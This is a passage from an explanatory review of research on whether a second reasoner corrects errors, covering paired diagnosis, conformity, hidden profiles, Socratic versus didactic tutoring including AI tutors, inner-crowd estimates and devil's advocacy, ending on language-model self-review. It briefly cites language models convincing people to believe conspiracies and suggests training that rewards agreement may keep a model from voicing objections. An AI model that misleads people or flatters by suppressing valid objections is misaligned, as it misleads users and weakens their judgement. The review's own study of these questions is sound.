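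### Pairs who talk and pairs who only pool

Medical diagnosis is closer to the work people might want a second reasoner to check. In *Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2015), 28 medical students worked alone and 60 worked in pairs on six simulated patients with breathing difficulties. Students working alone diagnosed 50% of the cases correctly, while pairs diagnosed 67.8% correctly.

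Two people could outperform one without exchanging arguments if each made a diagnosis alone, stated how confident they were, and the pair then adopted the more confident answer. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated such pairs from the answers of students who had worked alone. The simulated pairs got 56.7% right.

This middle figure shows that pooling two independent opinions accounts for 6.7 of the 17.8 percentage points gained. The remaining 11.1 must come from something that happens when people work together. They might notice each other's mistakes, combine fragments of knowledge or explain their reasoning more carefully. Without the simulation, two chances at the answer and a rough way of choosing between them could have explained the whole gain.

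A little arithmetic shows how well the pairs must have used their disagreements. Suppose that each student would be right half the time alone, and that the two students' errors are unrelated. Both would then be right in 25% of cases, both wrong in 25%, and exactly one right in the other 50%. Assume also that a pair never finds a diagnosis that neither student would have found alone. Its score is then 25% plus whatever it gains from the cases where exactly one is right:

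- Taking the more confident answer gives 56.7%, so it picks the right student in 31.7 of those 50 cases out of every hundred, or 63% of the time.
- Talking gives 67.8%, so it picks the right student in 42.8 of them, or 86% of the time.

With these assumptions no pair could exceed 75%. In reality students with the same training find the same cases hard, so their errors probably overlap. If exactly one student were right in only 40% of cases, the limit would fall to 70%, and the pairs who talked would already be close to it. Better conversation can raise a pair's score towards the limit, but raising the limit itself takes partners who make different mistakes, or who can jointly find answers that neither had. (Error correlation, which measures this overlap, becomes important when both checkers are AI systems.)

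The study had only 30 real pairs, so the 11-point benefit of talking is an uncertain estimate. The pairs also worked on each case together from the start, so the experiment shows the value of a second person while an assessment is forming. It did not test how well a second person could later break a fixation on a diagnosis that their partner had already settled on. The control-room studies are more relevant to that question, although they are less controlled.

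### When the more confident partner misleads

In the diagnosis study, taking the more confident answer helped a little. In *When Are Two Heads Better Than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) showed that the same rule does harm on some questions. He too paired people who had answered alone, without having them confer, and took the more confident member's answer to each two-choice question. This did better than relying on the pair's more accurate member on questions that most people got right, but worse on questions that most people got wrong.

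Koriat's explanation is that confidence in an answer tracks how many people share it more closely than how accurate it is. A person answering a question thinks of a few considerations, drawn from a stock that is much the same for everyone, and chooses the answer that most of those considerations favour. The more consistently the considerations favour that answer, the more confident the person is. If the shared stock mostly favours a wrong answer, people who choose it will tend to have more consistent considerations, and so more confidence, than people who answer correctly.

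Suppose that people draw on the same stock of considerations, 70% of which favour the wrong answer, and that each person thinks of five at random and chooses the answer most of them favour. About 84% of people will be wrong and 16% will be right. On average, 77% of the considerations that the wrong people thought of support their answer, compared with 64% for the right people. If a pair adopts the better-supported answer and tosses a coin when support is equal, its chance of being right is 10%, down from 16% for one person. If 70% of the stock had favoured the right answer instead, the same rule would have raised the chance from 84% to 90%.

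A second person may not correct fixation, because the misleading early cues that encourage it will lead many people in the same direction. The people they mislead will also tend to feel more confident. A second person who sees the same cues in the same order may well reach the same wrong answer independently, and the first person would then take the agreement as confirmation.

Koriat's result shows what would happen if the more confident person always prevailed. His pairs never spoke, so it does not show that discussion makes people worse on such questions. Most people also get the selection task wrong, yet discussion greatly improved their performance on it. The outcome depends on whether the person with the right answer can give reasons that the others recognise as better, or whether the group has to go by how sure people sound.

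### Silence and missing information

Even when good reasons exist, people may not voice them. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked 123 students to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Other members of the group, who were secretly working for him, sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. On those trials, the students agreed with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although people working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

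In Asch's experiments, a single person who contradicted the student had almost no influence, but students answered wrongly 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three. One ally who answered truthfully reduced errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Such conformity is therefore less of a danger for two people of equal standing than for someone who joins a team that has already agreed. This may not hold for a junior doctor with one senior colleague, because the students in Asch's groups had no authority over one another.

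Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Suppose three people are choosing between two treatments. Treatment A has six advantages and treatment B has four. All three people know B's four advantages, but each knows only two of A's, and no two people know the same ones. Each person alone will prefer B, by four advantages to two. If they share everything they know, they will prefer A, by six to four. If they only compare conclusions, they will find they agree on B and stop there.

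Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when a group can find the best option only by pooling information that its members hold separately. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one member had. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information.

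Similarly, the steam generator operator was the only one with a good view of the crucial evidence. In his case, a colleague learned of it by asking him a direct question. A colleague who had asked only whether he agreed that pressure was falling would have learned nothing new.

### Where a correct argument can win

*Group Problem Solving* (2011) summarises the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's decades of research on when a correct member persuades a group. Laughlin described problems as more or less "demonstrable", depending on four conditions. The group must agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic, and must have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show that it is right.

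On mathematical problems, which come closest to meeting all four conditions, one correct member is often enough for the group to adopt the right answer. On vocabulary and general knowledge questions, a correct member usually needs the support of another, because the others cannot check the answer by reasoning. A pair has no third member to provide that support, so a second reasoner who is right may fail to persuade the first. On matters of taste or value, groups mostly follow the majority.

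The correct answer to the selection task is easy to demonstrate. A student told to imagine a vowel behind the 7 can see at once that it would break the rule. Answers to the logic problems in the swapped-argument experiment can also be demonstrated, although people still rejected many valid arguments. A diagnosis can be only partly demonstrated. Two students can check whether a suspected disease fits a test result, but the results often fit several diseases, and the students may not know enough about any of them to recognise the right one.

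Real fixations meet one of the conditions unusually well, because Woods and Cook observed that fixated people can recognise the right assessment once someone points it out. They need somebody who has thought of it and is willing to say so. A second person is therefore a more promising remedy for fixation than for ignorance, where the first person may be unable to tell a good correction from a bad one. During an emergency, though, there may be little time to show that an assessment is right, and the decisive evidence may not yet have arrived. People then have to go by confidence, rank or how many people agree, none of which reliably identifies the person who is right.

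## Does questioning work better than telling someone the answer?

A second person can correct an error by asking about it or by saying what is wrong. In the simulated steam generator accident, a question was enough. But fixated people usually recognise the right assessment once someone points it out, so telling them might be quicker. Comparing people who talk to a questioner with people who work alone cannot show which method works better, because any benefit could come from having a partner rather than from the questions. A fairer test gives everyone a partner, who asks questions in one group and explains the error in the other.

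### Tutors who ask and tutors who explain

Research on tutoring comes closest to testing this. *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (Rosé, Moore and colleagues, 2001) randomly assigned 20 undergraduates to one of two styles of tutoring in basic electricity. The same tutor taught everyone through typed messages. In the didactic style, she explained the material and then asked about it. In the Socratic style, she tried to draw it out of the student with questions and gave away as little as possible.

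A common mistake was to look for a voltage across a closed switch. In one didactic exchange, the tutor explained that a voltage requires a difference in charge between two points, as across a battery or a bulb, and then asked where the student could attach the leads. In a Socratic exchange, she asked whether the switch was a source of electricity or something that used it up. After the student ruled out both, she asked whether the switch's two ends could differ in charge.

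The Socratic group's average score rose from 10.4 to 27.5, and the didactic group's rose from 14.3 to 25.5. This difference was suggestive but not significant (p < .1). By chance, the Socratic group had a higher average score on the SAT, a US college admission test (1161 compared with 961). When Rosé and colleagues adjusted for SAT scores, which they had for 17 students, the effect was not significant. They also point out that, for each of 47 rules, more Socratic than didactic students improved, which would be extremely unlikely if the results for each rule were independent and due to chance. But all 47 comparisons involve the same twenty people, so a group that learned faster would come out ahead on most of them.

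In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) had 11 tutors each teach one eighth-grade pupil about the circulatory system, using a text they read together. A week later, each tutor taught a new pupil and was told to replace explanations and feedback with prompts such as "What's going on here?" The tutors' explanatory statements fell from 327 per session to 7, and pupils talked nearly twice as much. Both kinds of session took about 1.8 hours.

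Test scores barely changed when tutors prompted pupils and gave almost no explanations. On four sets of questions, pupils whose tutors explained got 64%, 45%, 35% and 31% right, while pupils whose tutors prompted got 65%, 46%, 33% and 41%. With only eleven pupils per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The tutors had also taught the material once before they began prompting.

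Explanations were better, however, at conveying the particular facts that tutors stated. In the first round, tutors sometimes gave the answer to a test question. Their pupils earned 75% of the points on those questions, while the pupils whom the same tutors later prompted earned 44%. The prompted pupils must have made up the difference elsewhere. They also had a reliable text in front of them and turned to it far more often. Statements that Chi and colleagues classed as reading rose from 12 per session to 100.

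Neither study included pupils who worked alone. In an earlier experiment that Chi and colleagues describe, 14 pupils received largely content-free prompts, while 10 others read a similar text twice by themselves. The prompted pupils scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, so the average prompted pupil would be ahead of about 64% of the others if scores follow a bell curve. The benefit could come from having a partner or just from answering questions.

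*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reviews earlier experiments which suggest that much of the benefit of tutoring comes from answering questions. Tutoring usually beat reading a text or watching a lecture, but it usually did not beat study that also required students to solve problems or answer questions. In one experiment, adding deep questions to a computer tutor's lecture made the lecture more effective than a conversation with the same tutor, although the questions may also have added some content.

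VanLehn and colleagues then ran seven physics experiments in which texts and tutors covered the same content. Dialogue with a tutor was reliably better than reading only when beginners studied material written for more advanced students. A partner thus seems to matter most when people cannot work out the material from the text alone.

It may also work best to ask first and then tell. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* and found that students seldom learned anything unless they had reached an impasse, whatever the tutor explained. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how questions could help with fixation. A fixated person has often not reached an impasse, because their current answer still seems to work. A question that exposes a conflict could create an impasse, as Socrates's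 questions did for the slave boy, and an explanation might then be effective.

### A tutor that steps in after every attempt

The tutoring studies were small, but AI tutors make much larger comparisons affordable. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 American adults to turn word problems about fences into equations. They admitted only people who had failed a simple problem of this kind. Each participant attempted three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

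- The correct equation.
- The correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram.
- The same material and, after an error, two or three sentences from an AI system about that particular error.
- A typed conversation with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions.

The Socratic tutor ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had the correct equation and instructions to withhold it, but it revealed the equation if the learner had not found it after six replies. Everyone then took the same test.

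| Feedback | Harder versions of the practised problems | Problem type from the entry test | Several skills combined | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 min |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 min |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 min |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 min |

The learners with the Socratic tutor made 206 errors and corrected 131 of them, or 64%, during the conversations. On the practised skills, they scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two explanation groups, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations (p = .048). They showed no detectable gain on the other two kinds of problem.

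Asher and colleagues had predicted that Socratic tutoring would bring no benefit, so they probably weren't looking for this result. But the evidence is weak. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of .05, and the personalised group's low score accounts for part of the gap. The Socratic tutor beat the general explanation alone by six points, a difference that could easily arise by chance with about 100 people in each group.

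It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from asking questions. Only the Socratic group could try a problem again after an error, and its members also received sub-questions, personal feedback and encouragement. A program that only marked answers wrong and allowed another try might have produced some of the same gain. Because the Socratic sessions took nearly twice as long, the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems.

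A person's impression that a conversation helped is weak evidence that it did. People who used the Socratic tutor found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups did, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations in each case. They also felt better prepared for the test by 0.52 standard deviations, more than twice their actual advantage on the practised skills. People who received any kind of explanation or tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer did, but they did not reliably learn more.

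### Help that people have to ask for

The Socratic tutor in this experiment started a conversation whether or not the learner wanted one. Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, also asks guiding questions and withholds answers, but for a long time pupils had to open it themselves. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Within each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions.

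Maths scores in those grades rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. These gains are similar to those in other studies of Khan Academy practice without the AI tutor. In the second year, for which Oreopoulos and Low had message records, 96% of pupils used Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

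The trial did not compare questioning with telling students the answer, because the control grades continued with their usual remedial lessons and software. It showed that people who have made a mistake often decline help even when it is one click away. Someone fixated on a wrong diagnosis is even less likely to ask for help, because they have had no sign that they are wrong.

More active help seems to improve performance on the current problem more than it improves lasting learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same school district. AI support after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to be correct. A week later, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant, and were concentrated on practised material among pupils who had both the AI support and a requirement to show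 mastery before moving on.

Help that lets students solve more problems can even reduce how much they learn. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but Asher and colleagues point out that its users learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes. A teacher therefore has reason to avoid the unrestricted version, though someone who only needs the current work to be correct might reasonably prefer it, provided its answers are right.

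### Questions about opinions and beliefs

Students learning about electricity or fences are not very attached to their wrong answers. People may defend political opinions more firmly, and a popular suggestion is to ask them about their views instead of arguing.

Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, interviewed people in parks and outside coffee shops about young people who had entered the United States illegally as children. They continued only with interviewees who thought these young people should be allowed to stay. Of those who saw no video, 31 explained their view straight away. Another 30 first answered yes-or-no questions about whether the parents should be allowed to stay too, then the grandparents, other relatives and family friends, and finally whether people abroad who wanted to come should be allowed in.

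People gave, if anything, simpler explanations after answering questions meant to make them consider complications. Only 4% of those who answered the questions before explaining their view discussed both staying and deportation, compared with 25% of those who explained their view first. Two further groups of 35 watched a video before explaining their view. Among those who saw two actors debate the issue, 46% discussed both outcomes, compared with 29% of those who saw the same actors present the same ideas separately. Hearing objections and replies seems to have enriched people's thinking more than answering questions about their own position.

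The finding about questions rests on a difference of only a few people. The questions were also hardly Socratic, since they applied one principle to more and more cases, did not call for reasons, and stayed the same whatever the person said. The result is a reasonable warning against reading out a fixed list of questions, but it provides little evidence about a questioner who listens and follows up. Kuhn and colleagues also measured the richness of people's reasons, which doesn't show whether their conclusions were right.

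In *Socratic Questionnaires*, Hansen, Francis and Greening had a research assistant discuss philosophical scenarios with participants one at a time, ask them to justify their judgements, and mention that other people disagreed. Over three experiments, these participants' judgements did not consistently differ from those of people who filled in an ordinary survey. In the first experiment, 7 of the 40 people questioned revised an answer.

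The conversations were more useful for finding out how people had understood the questions. In the same experiment, 17 of the 40 had misunderstood a scenario or imagined something that was not in it. One participant was willing to kill a foreman to prevent a nuclear meltdown, and explained that this was easier because she had pictured him as a bad person. An ordinary survey would have recorded only her yes. The research assistant could uncover this without knowing the right answer to the moral question.

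### The same questions with and without a partner

Research on political questions also offers a cleaner comparison between being questioned and reflecting alone. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before a group discussion of a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some talked to an AI questioner, instructed to stay neutral, that helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent would reason. Others did the same three things alone, in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video.

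Participants then discussed the policy in groups of three. An AI model scored their messages for qualities such as how well they justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher after the AI questioner than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after written reflection. Written reflection was no better than the video. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed beforehand.

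This suggests that a responsive partner can add something to a set of questions. The same model questioned participants and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards a style it had encouraged, although Li and colleagues report good agreement with a second model and with human checks. More importantly, questions about these policies have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured the quality of discussion and cannot show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

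Compared with the video group, people who reflected alone in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower, which may be a healthy recognition of what they did not know. They also took slightly more extreme positions, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict, but this could be a chance result among many comparisons.

The AI questioner led people to reconsider sooner but had little effect on how much they reconsidered overall. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. After the group discussion, the average total change was about the same in all three conditions, apparently because talking to people who disagreed had prompted much of the same reconsideration.

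Cognitive therapy also uses Socratic questioning to change beliefs. If a patient is sure that her colleagues despise her, the therapist might ask what she has seen them do and what else could explain it. This resembles reviewing new work more than tutoring does, because the therapist cannot know what the colleagues think. But therapists mainly judge success by whether the patient's symptoms improve, and a less distressing belief is not necessarily more accurate. Even strong evidence that such questioning helps patients would therefore not show how well it corrects errors.

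Telling people the answer can work even on beliefs they are known for defending. Li and colleagues cite research by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced conspiracy beliefs. The AI supplied most of the reasoning and evidence, and people evaluated it. This challenges the idea that people give up a firmly held belief only if they reason their own way out of it, but it does not show that telling works better than asking.

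But telling someone the answer can also persuade them when the teller is wrong. Costello and colleagues titled their 2026 follow-up *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Like the selected examples in the number game, supplied evidence can lead a person towards or away from the truth, depending on who chose it and why.

### When the questioner does not know the answer

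Most of the tutoring evidence has a serious limitation as a guide to using a second reasoner to check new work, because the tutor knows the right answer and a reviewer often does not.

One learner in the fence experiment left out a whole side of a yard because that side contained a ten-foot gate. The AI tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it. That question nearly gives away the solution, and someone who had overlooked the same point could not have asked it. Knowing the correct equation also let the tutor recognise that the first attempt was wrong, notice when the learner had fixed it, and supply the answer if the questions failed.

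A reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has to question both, and may lead people to abandon right answers. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right. A tutor who questions only the 20 wrong ones, and gets people to correct 64% of them, raises the total to about 93. A reviewer who questions all 100 and gets the same share of errors corrected produces no net gain if people also abandon 16% of their right answers (0.16 × 80 = 12.8). If people correct only half as many errors because the reviewer's questions are less precise, abandoning 8% of their right answers cancels the gain.

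The experiment by Asher and colleagues cannot show how often questioning would lead people to abandon correct answers, because the tutor confirmed correct answers at once. In the swapped-argument experiments, around four in ten people rejected their own valid argument. Open questions might lead fewer people to do so than a rival answer does, but even a much lower rate would cancel the benefit of questioning.

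The 64% correction rate and the gain of 0.24 standard deviations therefore do not carry over to new work. The benefit of the largely content-free prompts is more likely to, because the questioner does not need to know the answer to use them. But the pupils had an accurate text to consult. A reviewer's "How do you know?" is probably most useful when there is something comparable to check against, such as the original data, a patient's test results or the source of a quotation. Questions can also reveal that someone has misread the problem or made an unstated assumption, as they did for Hansen and colleagues.

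It is less certain that Socratic questioning improves the finished work. In Degen (2026), *AI-mediated instructional guidance*, 65 students developed research questions with either a Socratic chatbot or an ordinary one that could suggest wording and answer directly. This task is more like reviewing new work than fence problems are, because a research question has no answer key. Students with the Socratic chatbot reported more reflection and independent thinking, but two raters' scores showed no detectable difference in the quality of their research questions. The study was small and not fully randomised, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

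A reviewer who has found a specific error should usually state it and explain why it is wrong. The pupils whose tutors told them the answers did much better on those questions than the pupils who had to work them out. Questions make more sense when the reviewer only suspects an error, or when the other person has evidence that the reviewer lacks, as the second operator did in the steam generator accident.

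## Can an appointed critic replace real disagreement?

People who want a second opinion often have nobody at hand who disagrees. They may be working alone, or their whole team may have accepted the same diagnosis. They can still argue against themselves or assign someone to object, whatever that person believes. An opposing argument produced this way is enough if people stay fixated only because they never consider the alternative, but not if the correction depends on someone who knows different things or sincerely holds another view.

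### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a way of arguing with oneself. Their participants held strong views about the death penalty. In earlier research, such people had read evidence for and against the claim that executions deter murder, and both sides became more convinced of their existing views. In the new experiment, the researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

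*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) reports that the appeal to fairness changed nothing. People who considered the opposite no longer rated the studies they agreed with as better, and their views did not become more extreme. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair. It seems the participants were willing to judge fairly but lacked a method for doing it.

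The death penalty experiment measured whether people treated both sides equally, not whether they reached the right answer. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two less flattering explanations for why the technique works. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or feel less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Becoming less certain would help someone who had made a wrong diagnosis, but the technique would also make people less sure of correct diagnoses.

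The technique can also backfire if people try too hard. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once its outcome is known. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who had to list ten showed more than usual. People apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that there were few alternatives. A fixated person who struggles to find objections could draw the same conclusion. Hearing someone else's objections would avoid that risk, because the listener does not have to think of them.

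### A second guess of one's own

Numerical questions have right answers, so they can test whether arguing with oneself makes people more accurate. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 Swiss students to date 40 historical events, and later to date them again. Half made a second estimate without further instructions. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then give a new one. The researchers averaged each student's two estimates and measured how much closer the average was to the truth than the first estimate.

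Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. Estimates of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either.

| Averaged with the first estimate | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Own second estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
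| Own second estimate after arguing with oneself | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The gap between the first two rows may largely reflect how Herzog and Hertwig measured improvement. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, noticed that students who just estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who argued with themselves. A repeated answer produces a gain of zero. Because Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median gain over the 40 questions, many zeros could hide gains on other questions. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

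Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real obstacle, and that their instructions had overcome it. But they accepted that the advantage depends on how it is measured. The instructions clearly made people change more answers, though it is much less clear that they improved accuracy more than a plain second attempt would have.

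One of the steps, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may even do harm. In nine studies with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, asked some people this question before they guessed again. It made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than the first. Someone who had guessed that 30% of people own an iPad, for instance, would be more likely to go even lower, although the true figure in one study was 43%. The question reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses on most items, and sometimes reversed it. It helped only when the correct answer was extreme.

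### Why another person's guess is worth more

The advantage of asking someone else is better established. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from three annual competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many small objects were in a large container and many guessed repeatedly. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be barely better than averaging one guess each from two people.

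To explain this, van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in a guess into a bias that the whole population shares, a lasting bias peculiar to the individual, and random noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes the individual biases. In the casino data, the individual biases had about twice the variance of the noise.

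Suppose noise contributes 1 unit to the expected squared error and individual bias contributes 2, ignoring shared bias for now. A single guess then has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging two guesses by the same person halves the noise contribution, leaving 2.5, and even infinitely many guesses would leave 2. Averaging one guess from each of two people halves both contributions, leaving 1.5.

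The same result follows from the correlation between the errors. If two guesses are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them leaves (1 + *r*)/2 of the squared error. In this example, the errors in two guesses by one person have a correlation of 2/3, so five sixths of the squared error remains. For two unrelated people the correlation is zero, so half remains.

Waiting before guessing again might make a person's two guesses less alike. Casino visitors who submitted two guesses at once reduced their squared error by 16–18% by averaging them, while those who waited more than five weeks reduced it by about 30%. But the visitors chose when to guess and could talk to one another, so some of the later guesses may have included other people's opinions. Experiments support a benefit from waiting less consistently. In Vul and Pashler's (2008) study, averaging reduced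 squared error by about 8% relative to the first guess when the second came immediately, and by about 18% when it came three weeks later. In a replication, *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), the reductions were about 8% and 10%.

Adding more people does not remove a bias that they all share. In 2015 the casino container held 22,186 chips, but the geometric mean, which suits such lopsided data better than the ordinary average, was 41,278 across more than 400,000 guesses. A second person who misjudged in the same way as the first would have been little help.

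These studies apply only partly to fixation. Diagnoses such as an infection and a drug reaction cannot be averaged, and a fixated person's attachment to their first idea would probably make their second attempt even more similar to it.

### The devil's advocate

The Catholic Church used to appoint an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against proposed saints. In research on management decisions, a devil's advocate criticises a plan without having to propose another. A related method, dialectical inquiry, challenges a plan with another based on opposite assumptions. Researchers have often compared both methods with giving people only an expert's recommendation.

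The results mostly favour having a critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research on devil's advocacy found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk studied groups that met in person or communicated by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation. Measuring both matters because a group can list many options and still choose badly.

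It is harder to say how large the benefit is in real decisions. Much of the early research used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict a quantity from several unreliable cues. Accuracy on this task is easy to score, but Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, warned that features of the task, such as the order in which people received the material, might have biased the results. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a more realistic planning problem. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. Every group used one of the two methods, so the experiment cannot show whether either was better than ordinary discussion.

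### Does the critic have to mean it?

Most of this research compares an appointed critic with no critic. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an appointed critic is as good as a person who really disagrees. In one of their experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case with three others and favoured a low payment. In some groups everybody agreed. In others, one person argued for a high payment, either because that was his real opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments, and the dissenter used the same ones in both cases.

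Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, and the role seemed to do little to broaden their thinking. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to break a fixation, because people who have listened to an official critic may feel that they have dealt with the other side. But a list of thoughts doesn't show whether anyone made a worse decision.

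Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. In one version, people knew the devil's advocate believed the position he had been told to argue. In another they knew he rejected it, and in a third they didn't know what he thought. A sincere dissenter was more effective than any of these advocates. Measuring solutions is closer to measuring decisions than listing thoughts is, but a group could still come up with good solutions and choose a worse one.

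Listeners are partly right to take an appointed critic less seriously than a sincere one. Suppose 20 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, and a sincere colleague disputes 14 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. When she objects, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong rises from 20% to 14/22, or 64%. A critic whose job is to object every time will dispute all 100, so the chance stays at 20% until somebody examines the argument, and the objection can help only if the listener is able to judge it.

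That cannot be the whole explanation, because people also responded less to an advocate who was known to believe what he was saying. The role itself seems to have weakened the challenge. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that sincere disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

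### The case for assigned dissent

A team that agrees on a wrong diagnosis has no sincere dissenter to choose over an appointed one. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion, but a team cannot produce such disagreement on demand. It can bring in somebody with a fresh view, as the control-room researchers suggested, and hope that this person disagrees. If it cannot bring anyone in, it must choose between an appointed critic and none, and the evidence favours appointing one.

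The role also protects whoever performs it. A junior doctor who doubts a consultant's diagnosis may keep quiet, but she can safely raise the doubt if the consultant has asked her to look for problems. Nemeth's experiments could not detect this benefit because the researchers wrote the arguments and made sure that somebody delivered them. Assigning the role probably makes the objection less effective, since the advocate who believed his assigned position was less effective than someone who simply disagreed, but a weaker objection is still better than silence if it contains the decisive evidence.

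A language model can also be told to object whenever nobody disagrees. For the favourable results to apply, its objections would have to be more convincing when the work is wrong than when it is right. If it can criticise sound and faulty work equally well, the instruction will create doubt but correct few errors. The model would also need knowledge that the first reasoner lacked or had not used. A model that criticises its own answer may be more like a student guessing again with the same biases.

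A model has no career to protect, but training that rewards agreement might still keep it from raising objections it could have produced, and an instruction to criticise might elicit them. Readers who know the model was told to object may dismiss its criticism, as people did with the devil's advocate, while readers who don't know may take a routine objection as evidence of a real fault and abandon correct work.

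## Do language models become fixed on their own errors?

Self-review, in which a model checks its own output, can fail through ignorance, when the model does not know enough to recognise an error, or through fixation, when it knows enough but still leaves the error in place. Language models fail in both ways, and researchers could not tell the two apart in the earliest experiments.

### Degeneration of thought

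Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, named this problem "degeneration of thought", which they defined as a model's failure to produce new ideas through self-reflection once it has become confident in an answer, even if it is wrong. They had a model reflect for five rounds, marked by hand whether each round disagreed with the one before, and found that disagreement was rare. Their experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and two versions of Vicuna, a small open model, all now several generations old.

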